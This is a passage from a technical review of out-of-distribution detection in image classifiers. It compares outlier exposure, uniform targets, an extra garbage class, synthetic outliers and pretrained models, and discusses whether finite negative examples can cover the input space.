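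| CIFAR-100 | Far | 54.8% | 51.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 52.6% | 51.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.2% | 34.3% |

The largest gap is on far outliers for CIFAR-100, but both figures varied by about three percentage points between training runs. Differences in training, scores and test images therefore probably explain most of the advantage that Thulasidasan and colleagues found. The same differences might also explain the opposite finding by Hendrycks and colleagues, but this can't be checked without figures or training details for the reject class.

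### A test on apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reports a much larger difference on a more practical task, sorting photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and a healthy class. The negative examples were 1,600 varied photographs from ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because ImageNet classifiers mislabel them with high confidence. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC.

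| Training | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs, no outliers | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% |
| Uniform target | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Extra class | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

The classifier with the extra class detected outliers almost perfectly, and it was slightly more accurate on the leaves than the ordinary classifier. Shah still treats it as an approximate upper bound because it needs labelled outliers during training. But this requirement doesn't distinguish it from the uniform target, which used the same 1,600 images and also relied on knowing that they were outliers.

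The two networks differed in more than the target, which is a better reason for caution. The extra-class network started from general ImageNet features and was trained on leaves and outliers together. The uniform-target network started from a finished leaf classifier and was trained further at a lower learning rate, because training with outliers from the start was unstable. The extra-class network also used a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of softmax. That change alone, without any outliers in training, raised AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. The 41.5% baseline is uncertain, since the paper's text gives 58% for what seems to be the same test.

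Energy-based fine-tuning offers a fairer comparison with the uniform target. Both methods started from the same leaf classifier and used the same outliers, and the energy method did better on all three test sets, especially flowers. Since the ideal energy depends only on p(i|x), this suggests that p(i|x) was the more useful quantity here. That makes sense for such a narrow task, because apple leaves look much alike and almost any collection of other photographs can teach a network to tell them from everything else. Which disease a leaf has can be much less clear, so a score that includes the class probabilities penalises genuine leaves with ambiguous symptoms. CIFAR has the opposite difficulty, because its near outliers differ from the real data only in the object they show.

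### Whether uniform targets are too uniform

Wan and colleagues criticise the uniform target for ignoring what an outlier resembles. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the target gives both classes the same probability. From the derivative p_k − 1/K, they show that a small training step of size η changes the gap between the logits of classes i and j to

$$(z_i - z_j) - \eta\,(p_i - p_j).$$

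The class with the higher logit also has the higher probability, so the gap between the logits always shrinks. Some researchers call this over-softening and argue that it makes outliers harder to separate from real images.

The shrinking is real, but it is weak evidence that detection gets worse. Wan and colleagues measure separation as the average confidence on real images minus the average confidence on outliers. For a given confidence on real images, separation is largest when the classifier gives every class equal probability on every outlier, which is what the uniform target trains it to do. Any harm would therefore have to come from a side effect on real images or on new kinds of outlier. Their main theorem gives only an upper limit on the separation, which doesn't imply a lower limit on what is possible.

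An ideal network wouldn't lose the resemblance entirely either. Suppose a picture of a bus has a p(i|x) of 0.2 and would be a truck with probability 0.9 if it came from the real data. The ideal output for "truck" is then 26%, as for image A above. Every bus in the outlier set has a uniform target, but training on similar pictures of real trucks raises the output for "truck".

Their alternative, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened version of the network's own output. It divides the logits by a temperature T above 1 before applying softmax:

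$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(z / T).$$

In the earlier example of static with a logit of 6 for the digit 3, a temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the target for that digit is 69% instead of 10%. If T stayed at 2, the target would flatten along with the network's output, so the gap would still shrink towards zero, but more gradually. In AOE, training also adjusts T, with a term that favours flatter targets.

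AOE lowered FPR95 compared with the uniform target in all six settings above. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 19.8% to 17.4% for near outliers and from 13.1% to 10.6% for far ones. On CIFAR-100, it fell by less than one point for near outliers, but from 54.8% to 46.1% for far ones. This is strange if the benefit comes from preserving resemblances, which should matter most for outliers that closely resemble a real class.

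A control experiment also casts doubt on the explanation. Wan and colleagues labelled each outlier with a randomly chosen real class and got results close to those of the uniform target. On near outliers, FPR95 with random labels was 20.5% for CIFAR-10 and 31.0% for CIFAR-100, compared with 19.8% and 30.7% with the uniform target. The analysis of ideal networks predicts this, because random labels average out to a uniform target. Labelling every outlier wrongly therefore does little damage, as long as the errors favour no class.

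The large gain on far outliers may also depend on the network. It came from ResNet-18, which is fairly small. On the same test, a wider network trained with the uniform target already had an FPR95 of 36.3%, and AOE reduced it only to 35.0%.

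## Which negative examples teach a network to reject new ones

In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, changing the training outliers had a bigger effect than changing the target. A good set of outliers might need to be large, varied, realistic, or similar to the real classes. These properties are hard to test separately, because a collection with more kinds of object usually has more images too.

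### Realism and variety

An easy way to make outliers is to add noise to the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, but the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise and became no better at detecting other outliers.

Real photographs helped much more than GAN-generated images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network alongside Lee's GAN, then trained it further on web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. The further training lowered its FPR95 from 37.3% to 11.8%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 66.2% to 49.0%. Because the improved networks had seen both kinds of outlier, these figures measure what real images add to generated ones. The generated images probably contributed little, since a similar CIFAR-10 network reached 9.5% with the photographs alone.

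Hendrycks and colleagues measured the effect of variety by training a CIFAR-10 classifier with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. They report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. Flagging more images raises recall but usually lowers precision, and AUPR is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. These tests had one outlier for every five real images, so guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%. The first and last rows of the table come from the main outlier exposure experiment.

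| Training outliers | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Going beyond 50 classes barely helped. Each class has 500 training images, so the early gains could come from having more images as well as more variety. But the number of images can't easily explain why Tiny Images, a more varied collection, did better. All 100 classes together contain 50,000 images, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 Tiny Images worked almost as well as the larger sample they normally used.

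Training outliers don't have to resemble the outliers that appear later. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers became better at detecting icons such as emojis. At the threshold that caught 95% of the icons, it rejected 0.3% of genuine house numbers, down from 11.4%. The source of the training outliers can also matter little. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg's books, a film-review classifier's AUROC for detecting outliers changed only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

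### Closeness to the real classes

A network can tell very different outliers from the real images by texture or colour alone, as it can with noise. Close outliers remove some of these cues. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) compared three sets of outliers by training two CIFAR-100 networks with them and testing the networks on Tiny ImageNet. Artificially generated images close to the CIFAR-100 classes helped most, followed by CIFAR-10 photographs and then house numbers.

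Outliers close to the training data aren't enough if they lack variety. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly improved on ordinary training. The two results are compatible, since CIFAR-10 could help more than house numbers and still help very little.

Concentrating on the hardest outliers also has a drawback. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers the network found difficult, detection of the most difficult test outliers improved, but noise became slightly harder to detect. The network apparently needs some crude examples to learn about crude inputs. Researchers have since disagreed about how strictly to filter outliers. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes one method, ATOM, as based on the view that most auxiliary outliers don't improve the decision boundary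 or even harm it, and another, DOS, as based on the view that selecting outliers by uncertainty alone is too narrow.

Close outliers are also hard to find when the list of real classes is long. With a thousand classes, almost any photograph is likely to contain something on the list. In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) used photographs of places as outliers for an ImageNet classifier and ImageNet photographs as outliers for a classifier of places, and had to remove the classes that appeared in both. They concluded that training on outliers can help if a developer finds suitable images, but that finding them is impractical for large datasets.

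### How few outliers can be enough

A network can sometimes learn a lot from very few outliers. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise a single class, such as airplanes, and reject everything else, which makes them garbage-class classifiers with only one real class. The training data contained images of that class and a random sample of other pictures, none of which came from the classes in the test.

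On 30 ImageNet classes, the best earlier method had an average AUROC of 85.7%. An ordinary classifier beat it with 64 outliers and reached 97.7% with the full outlier collection. On CIFAR-10, the classifier needed 128 outliers to compete with the best methods that used none. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, later compared the classifier with a stronger method, which scored 91.6% on the ImageNet classes without outliers. The classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat that method.

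Ruff and colleagues suggest that photographs are so informative because they contain features at many scales, from fine textures to whole shapes. One picture of a street therefore gives many examples of what an airplane isn't. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers, which removes the fine detail first. Even slight blurring made detection on ImageNet much worse. This fits their explanation, but the network could also have learned to separate the blurred outliers from the unblurred airplanes by sharpness alone, which wouldn't help with sharp test images.

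With very few outliers, the shape of the region the network accepts also matters. An ordinary classifier divides its feature space with a flat boundary and accepts everything on one side, however far away. Ruff and colleagues also tested a hypersphere classifier, which accepts only features near a centre. If the network turns image x into the feature vector φ(x), the probability that x belongs to the real class is

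$$p(x) = e^{-\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2}.$$

A feature vector of length 0.5 gives a probability p(x) of 78% that the image is real, and one of length 2 gives 1.8%. The loss is −log p(x) for a real image, which pulls its features towards the centre, and −log(1 − p(x)) for an outlier, which pushes them away. Like the radial basis function units of the 1990s, this design rejects distant features by default, but it measures distance in a space that the network has learned. In Liznerski and colleagues' tests, it beat the ordinary classifier when trained with fewer than about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10, or fewer than about 32 on ImageNet. With more outliers, the ordinary classifier was slightly better.

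Liznerski and colleagues also looked for the single most useful outlier. For ten ImageNet classes, the hypersphere classifier reached an average AUROC of 79.3% with one well-chosen image per class, about as good as with 32 random ones. However, they chose each image with an evolutionary search that used the test results, which a developer wouldn't have. With the worst image the search found, the ordinary classifier's AUROC was 26.3%, far below chance. The worst images often had colours similar to the real class, so outliers close to that class may be a poor choice when only a few are used.

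These small numbers apply to a fairly easy task. When Liznerski and colleagues made all classes but one real, the networks needed more outliers, because the real images were more varied. Random photographs also helped little with small differences. On MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured items, the network has to tell an intact screw or bottle from a defective one. With all the ImageNet outliers, the ordinary classifier scored about 66% and the hypersphere classifier about 70%, while the best specialised method scored about 99%. Changing the number of outliers made almost no difference.

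### Large pretrained models

A model already trained on a huge collection of images may need fewer outliers, or none. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP without further training by comparing each image with two phrases, "a photo of a [class]" and "a photo of something." The second phrase acts as a garbage class. They also trained CLIP further with outliers. The table gives average AUROC for recognising one class and rejecting the rest.

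| Real class from | Ordinary classifier, with outliers | CLIP, no further training | CLIP, trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 97.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Bird species | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

With CLIP, the outliers were almost unnecessary for everyday objects and birds, but they still mattered for handwritten digits. Liznerski and colleagues warn that pretraining data can overlap with the test anomalies, which may explain part of CLIP's success. However, CLIP's developers had found that removing overlapping images usually made little difference.

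A developer who already knows some of the likely outliers can train on them directly. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls this few-shot outlier exposure. It trains a small network on features from a pretrained vision transformer, using the real images and a handful of known outliers, which can share one extra class or keep separate labels. The pretrained features already separate many kinds of object, so the small network only has to learn which groups to reject. Having examples of the relevant outliers makes this easier than learning to reject every kind.

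### Synthetic outliers

Real outliers may be unavailable or may not match the fine distinctions between real classes. *BootOOD* (2025) raises this problem about near outliers in particular. Several methods therefore create outliers from the real data. Many work with features instead of pixels because a feature vector has far fewer dimensions than an image.

*VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, is an influential example, designed for object detectors. During training, it stores the most recent feature vectors of each class in a queue. From these it estimates each class's mean μ_k and the covariance Σ, which describes how the features spread around the mean. It then treats the class as a Gaussian distribution and draws outliers from the thin outer part:

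$$v \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma), \quad \text{keeping } v \text{ only if its density is below } \varepsilon.$$

A suitable ε is hard to know in advance. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) describes the usual shortcut of drawing many vectors and keeping the least likely one. The number of draws controls how far the outlier lies from the mean. With two features, each with a standard deviation of 1, half of all draws land within 1.2 of the mean. The furthest of 100 draws is typically about 3.2 away, and the furthest of 10,000 about 4.4.

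The network's last layer then computes logits for the virtual outliers, and their energy is calculated from those logits. Salehi and colleagues explain that training pushes the energy of real objects below zero and the energy of virtual outliers above zero. The last layer thus learns to give low logits just outside each class's cluster of features.

Detection depends on how far the outliers lie from the real data. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) replaced the Gaussian with a flexible learned distribution and varied the number of draws. With more draws, detection improved at first, as the least likely draw moved out of the real data. It then got worse because the outliers were too far away to show the network where the real data ended. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (2023) assumes no overall shape for a class. It finds real feature vectors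 near the edge of the data and draws outliers from a small Gaussian around each.

A virtual outlier has no pixels, so it gives the earlier layers no example of a strange image. If those layers turn an abstract pattern into features near the middle of the "dog" cluster, outliers around the edge of the cluster won't help. Methods that create whole images don't have this limitation. Dream-OOD, for instance, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make photorealistic outliers. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) starts from a real training image x and computes the gradient G of its correct class's logit. It then forms

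$$x' = x + \alpha G.$$

With a large enough α, the change destroys the features that define the class, even though it raises the class's logit. The network then trains to give low-confidence predictions for x'. This resembles retraining on fooling images, except that each image comes from one step instead of a long search.

Other methods modify real outliers. MixOE blends the pixels of a real image and an outlier, and DivOE alters outliers to make them more varied and informative. A later section covers training on the worst alterations. POEM instead selects outliers near the boundary with the real data. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three with ordinary outlier exposure. The table gives average FPR95, the share of outliers accepted.

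| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers as collected | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| Outliers blended with real images (MixOE) | 13.6% | 70.1% |
| Altered outliers (DivOE) | 11.7% | 60.1% |
| Selected outliers (POEM) | 17.8% | 67.8% |

Only DivOE improved on the original outliers on both datasets, and only by about two percentage points. Blending made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and worsened results on ImageNet. POEM did worse on both, but it also uses a different loss, so its selection of outliers may not be the cause. Refining a large and varied set of real outliers seems to help much less than having such a set in the first place.

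### Learning the dataset instead of the content

Outliers usually come from a different collection than the real images, with different cameras, cropping or compression. A network can learn these differences and still do well on a benchmark whose test outliers also come from other collections. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues found that their text detectors worked much better after they edited the outlier sentences to resemble the real data, because the raw sentences contained easy clues to their source.

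In Shen and colleagues' detailed results, a CIFAR-10 network accepted 54% of the shrunken LSUN photographs and 61% of the Places365 ones before outlier exposure, but 0% and 45% afterwards. Since both sets show scenes, the network can't simply have learned that scenes are outliers. The gap probably arose because the LSUN images share traces of resizing with the training outliers, which came from Tiny ImageNet. Content may explain part of it, because some photographs of places also include cars or ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes.

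*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark that penalises this shortcut. It sorts test images by what they show, so a picture of a cat counts as in-distribution for CIFAR-10 even if it comes from another dataset. The auxiliary images are unlabelled pictures from Tiny ImageNet, some of which also show the in-distribution classes. On this benchmark, a network trained with outlier exposure accepted 50.5% of outliers, compared with 46.0% for a network trained without outliers.

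This failure has other possible explanations besides the shortcut. Plain outlier exposure treats every auxiliary image as an outlier, so here it trained the network to assign low confidence to some images of real cats and trucks. The figure for outlier exposure also seems to come from an earlier paper, where the training may have been different.

To address this, Peng and colleagues sort the auxiliary images during training. After 30 epochs, they use energy to compare each auxiliary image with the labelled ones. They add an image to the real data, under its predicted label, if it looks more in-distribution than 90% of the labelled images. They treat it as an outlier if it looks less in-distribution than 70% of them, and they ignore the rest. This reduced the share of outliers the network accepted to 13.1%, compared with 20.5% without the ignored group. The thresholds need care, however, because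 the network accepted 85.3% of outliers when the first was set to 60% and the second to 90%.

A network that relies on differences between datasets can also fail on real classes that look unfamiliar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained using outlier exposure. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar objects, though not on handwritten digits. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images of the real classes with a changed appearance. The retrained AlexNet that rejected recognizable PicBreeder pictures for their style had a similar problem. Ordinary test accuracy won't reveal this problem, because the test images usually look like the training images.

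### Results from 2026

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) studied how detection improves as outliers become available, using text instead of images. Their detector uses the internal feature vectors that a language model produces for each token (a word or part of a word) when summarising BBC news articles. Earlier methods averaged these vectors, which can hide an anomaly. If a normal text has vectors near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a strange one has vectors near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both average to roughly zero. AP-OOD learns which tokens to give more weight, then measures how far the weighted result is from that of the training texts.

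The detector can train without outliers, and when it did, its average AUROC on four kinds of unfamiliar text was 98.9%. When outliers are available, it uses the same loss as the hypersphere classifier, with its own distance in place of the length of the feature vector. Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of web texts used as outliers from zero to 10,000, and AUROC rose with the number. They caution that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary, so outliers that poorly match the texts encountered in use could misplace it. Adding more outliers doesn't remove this risk, as results on the manufacturing photographs showed.

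Shen and colleagues' own method, RecOE, uses outliers to shape the network's features. It learns two subspaces, one that captures the main ways in which real images' features vary and another that does the same for the training outliers. A subspace here is like a flat sheet through the feature space, but with more dimensions. To test an image, RecOE scales its feature vector to length one, subtracts the average for each group, and projects the result onto that group's subspace. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the vector and its projection:

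$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat{z}_j - U_j U_j^{\top} \hat{z}_j \rVert^2, \qquad S(x) = E_{\text{aux}}(x) - E_{\text{in}}(x).$$

The columns of U_j span subspace j, and ẑ_j is the centred feature vector. A high score S means the real-image subspace fits better. Suppose the vectors have only two features, the averages are zero, and the subspaces are the horizontal axis for real images and the vertical axis for outliers. The vector (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.36 for real images and 0.64 for outliers, so its score is 0.28. The vector (0.28, 0.96) has a score of −0.84 and looks like an outlier.

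Training adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss. The first reduces each group's error in its own subspace, the second penalises a small error in the wrong subspace, and the third penalises directions that the two subspaces share. The whole network and the subspaces train together, so the features can also move apart.

On CIFAR-10, RecOE accepted 4.4% of outliers on average, compared with 13.8% for ordinary outlier exposure. On ImageNet, it accepted 36.3%, compared with 61.9%. The next table shows the ImageNet results separately for near and far outliers. Mahalanobis++ and KPCA use only the features of real images, while PFS and VPC, like RecOE, train on outliers.

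| Method | Training outliers | Near, FPR95 | Far, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 71.2% | 27.9% |
| KPCA | No | 67.9% | 29.7% |
| PFS | Yes | 68.2% | 52.2% |
| VPC | Yes | 63.3% | 49.8% |
| RecOE | Yes | 41.2% | 31.5% |

On far outliers, RecOE did slightly worse than the two methods that needed no outliers. Its advantage is on near outliers, where outlier exposure has usually helped least. But the near outliers in this test were scene photographs from SUN and Places. An ImageNet classifier mostly learns objects, so these scenes are probably easier to reject than a dog breed outside its training classes.

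The comparison with Mahalanobis++ and KPCA also combines the effects of training the subspaces and further training the network. Those methods used a network with 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while further training raised RecOE's to 75.7%. When Shen and colleagues froze the original network and trained only the subspaces, the average FPR95 was 46.8%, compared with 48.6% for KPCA. Most of RecOE's lead over these two methods therefore depends on further training the network.

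RecOE gave mixed results on a harder test. Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as real data and 800 others as training outliers, so the network couldn't separate the two groups by which dataset they came from. RecOE did better than ordinary outlier exposure at the one threshold that FPR95 measures (63.6% compared with 69.2%, where lower is better), but it ranked the images less well overall, with an AUROC of 80.8% compared with 85.8%.

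None of the detection results in this section comes from a search for images that raise the retrained network's confidence. The test outliers for RecOE were all photographs and textures from fixed collections. An attacker with access to the network could use the gradient of S to search for a meaningless image whose features fit the real-image subspace. Shen and colleagues didn't test whether such a search would succeed.

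## Whether a finite set of negative examples can cover the input space

Better and more varied outliers improve detection, so a large enough set might seem able to protect the whole input space. The argument that no finite set can do this has three steps:

1. There are far more possible images than any training set could contain.
2. Training settles the network's output only on images like its training examples.
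3. On all other images the network is free to give a real class high confidence, so some meaningless images will fool it.

The first step is true but proves little. The other two depend on how the network is built.

### Counting the images

Training sets can include only a tiny fraction of possible images, for the real classes as well as for negative examples. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, so a billion negative examples would include only one in every 10¹⁸⁷⁹ of them. Brightening each pixel in a single image of a 3 by either zero or one level out of 256, which nobody would notice, gives 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, images of the same 3. MNIST has only about 6,000 training examples of each digit, yet networks label about 99% of new digits correctly because they learn features that many images share.

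A classifier could reject nearly all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images without any negative examples, for instance by accepting only images within a fixed distance of a training digit. Success therefore depends on how the network generalizes from the examples it has, rather than on the size of the input space.

Generalizing from negative examples is harder than generalizing from digits. New digits come from the same source as the training digits, so a low error rate on held-out digits predicts a low error rate in use. Meaningless images have no single source, and an attacker can choose them. They also have little in common. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the features that separate real images from outliers change from one set of outliers to another. Scarselli, a neural-network theorist at the University of Siena, gives the example of a system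 that checks five-euro banknotes, whose developers can collect genuine notes but not every other kind of image.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves that more diverse auxiliary outliers lower an upper bound on the detector's generalization error, which is its average error on new data. This partly answers the coverage argument and is a reason to collect varied outliers, but a bound on average error doesn't rule out a confident label for a particular rare image.

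### Images that neither source produces

The second step of the argument follows partly from the definition of p(i|x), the probability that an image x is in-distribution. This probability depends on how common x is in each of the two training sources. If neither source ever produces x, then x lies outside the support of both distributions, so both densities are zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0.

The training loss doesn't constrain the network's output on such an image either, since it averages only over images from the two sources. Two networks that agree on the supports of both sources have the same expected loss, even if they disagree everywhere else. More examples from the same two sources would not change this.

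Suppose an input is a single number. Real inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and negative examples lie between 0 and 0.2. Here are two possible estimates of p(i|x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function:

$$A(x) = \sigma(40(x - 0.3)), \qquad B(x) = \sigma(8 - 400(x - 0.5)^2)$$

| Input | Source | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Negative example | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.4 | Real | 98.2% | 98.2% |
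| 0.6 | Real | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| 0.9 | Neither | 100.0% | 0.0% |

A and B both fit the training data well, but they give opposite answers at 0.9 because A accepts everything to the right of a single boundary, while B accepts only a band. Which answer a network gives there depends on its design and the training algorithm, because the data fits both. A gap in the negative examples therefore doesn't have to cause a confident mistake, since a network with a design like B's would reject inputs in the gap by default.

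### Uniform noise as the negative examples

An obvious response is to draw negative examples from a source that can produce every image. Uniform noise gives each pixel a random value between 0 and 1, so its support is the whole space of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a training source with full support because p(i|x) is then defined for every image.

The density of uniform noise is 1 at every image. Writing λ for p(o)/p(i), Bayes' rule gives

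$$p(i|x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|i) + \lambda}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p(x|i) = \lambda\,\frac{p(i|x)}{1 - p(i|x)}.$$

The second equation recovers the density of the real images from p(i|x). A network that perfectly distinguished real images from uniform noise would therefore be a density model and would rank all images by that density.

Even this ideal network would accept strange images too easily. Uniform noise produces any particular 28-by-28 image with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸⁸⁸. If the real source produces some strange image with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, that is still about 10⁸⁸⁸ times its probability under the noise, so p(i|x) is practically 1. To reject the image, a developer would need a threshold extremely close to 1.

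Finite samples cause a more serious problem. Although the noise source has support everywhere, the chance that a noise image comes within 0.1 of a given picture at every pixel is at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. In practice, all the samples will look like static, and training will never include one that looks like a digit, a photograph or even a smooth pattern.

Static is also very easy to recognise. In uniform noise, neighbouring pixels differ by a third of the brightness range on average. A CIFAR-sized colour image has about 3,000 horizontal pairs of neighbouring values, so the average for a single noise image is nearly always within 0.02 of that figure. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually much more alike, so a network can learn only this feature and still separate static from photographs.

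Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from uniform noise, and its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs. They compared it with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates density directly. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the real data.

| Test outliers | Trained against noise | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |
| Smoothed noise | 47.1% | 77.9% |
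| House numbers | 71.2% | 7.1% |
| Classrooms | 34.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 53.0% |
| Mean of seven sets, without uniform noise | 45.9% | 57.1% |

In theory the two columns should be the same. They match on uniform noise but differ greatly on house numbers and classrooms, which Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute to chance. The result for smoothed noise is the most informative about meaningless inputs. After training on static, the network was no better than random guessing at rejecting blurred static.

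### ReLU networks far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved how one common type of network behaves far from the data, regardless of the training examples. Its units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant.

Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of t. As long as the same units stay on, every logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The network thus divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are

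$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k.$$

Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The proof has three steps:

1. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and come back. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually enters one and stays there.
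2. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, a straight line in α with slope v_k·x.
3. If one class has the steepest slope, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, with max or average pooling. It requires that inputs can grow without limit and that no two classes have identical weights v_k in the last region. It excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

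For example, suppose a network has three classes, the ray reaches its last region before α = 4, and training with the uniform target has worked perfectly on a negative example at α = 4. The logits beyond that point are 0.5(α − 4), 0.2(α − 4) and 0.

| α | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 3, 1.2, 0 | 82% |
| 20 | 8, 3.2, 0 | 99.2% |
| 40 | 18, 7.2, 0 | 99.998% |

Further training might make the slopes ten times smaller, but confidence would still reach 82% at α = 64. Dividing the logits by a temperature also only delays the rise in confidence. Only an exact tie between the steepest slopes would prevent it, and Hein and colleagues know of no way to enforce one in training. So if inputs could grow without limit, the uniform target would fail on almost every ray, however many negative examples the developer used. This conclusion is stronger than that of the counting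 argument and doesn't depend on counting.

### Why an extra class may do better far away

The theorem does not specify which class receives high confidence. If the network has a garbage class, the confident answer far from the training data might be "garbage," which is what the developer wants. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) recommends an extra class for this reason.

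Adding a garbage logit of 5 + 0.8(α − 4) to the example above gives garbage a probability of 98% at the negative example. Its slope is steeper than any other, so its probability tends to 1 as α increases. With a slope of 0.4, the output at the negative example is the same, but the first real class overtakes garbage at α = 54 and has a probability of 99% at α = 100. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the favourable outcome.

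They tested both targets on points in a plane. The two real classes were round clusters centred 20 units apart, and the test outliers filled a square 100 units wide. When the negative examples lay close to the clusters, the network with the uniform target was highly confident about many distant points, while the network with the extra class rejected the distant points. Results were similar with different numbers of units or dimensions, and with sigmoid units instead of ReLUs, although the false confidence was less extreme with sigmoid units. When the negative examples filled the whole square, both targets worked.

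These results conflict with the toy experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which the uniform target worked better with nearby negative examples than with widely spread ones. This may be partly because they used too few widely spread examples to fill the larger square, while the nearby ones may have surrounded the clusters more thoroughly.

Surrounding the data with negative examples is difficult even in two dimensions. Vernekar and colleagues trained a GAN to generate points around the clusters, using Lee's method but without first training the classifier on suitable outliers. The generated points were close to the clusters but covered only part of their boundary. Adding an extra class for negative examples can then fail too, because its advantage depends on negative examples surrounding the data on every side.

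### Pixel values have limits

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, which can't be scaled up indefinitely because each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. To test whether scaling could still produce confident answers, they scaled up uniform noise until an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence. They then reduced all values above 1 to 1, to make the images valid again, and counted how often confidence was above 95%.

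| Training data | Median multiplier | Valid images above 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

With a multiplier of 8.1, about 88% of the values are 1, so the valid image is mostly white. These networks were almost always confident about such images, and the only search was for the multiplier. However, they were trained without negative examples. Training on worst-case noise, which the next section covers, cut the share of confident labels for CIFAR-10 to 3.4%.

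The theorem doesn't prove that negative training must fail when pixel values are limited. Confident mistakes are still possible, because they only require one logit to be well above the others, which can happen at any distance. In Vernekar and colleagues' experiment, this happened inside the square. For images, the searches are more direct evidence. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, kept finding new fooling images over 15 rounds.

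### What a learner can know without seeing the outliers

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied the problem without assuming any particular images. Their learner must detect outliers after training only on real inputs. They fix a collection of possible situations, each with one source of real inputs and one source of outliers. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds in every situation. An outlier source may produce the same image every time, so this requirement comes close to protection against the worst input.

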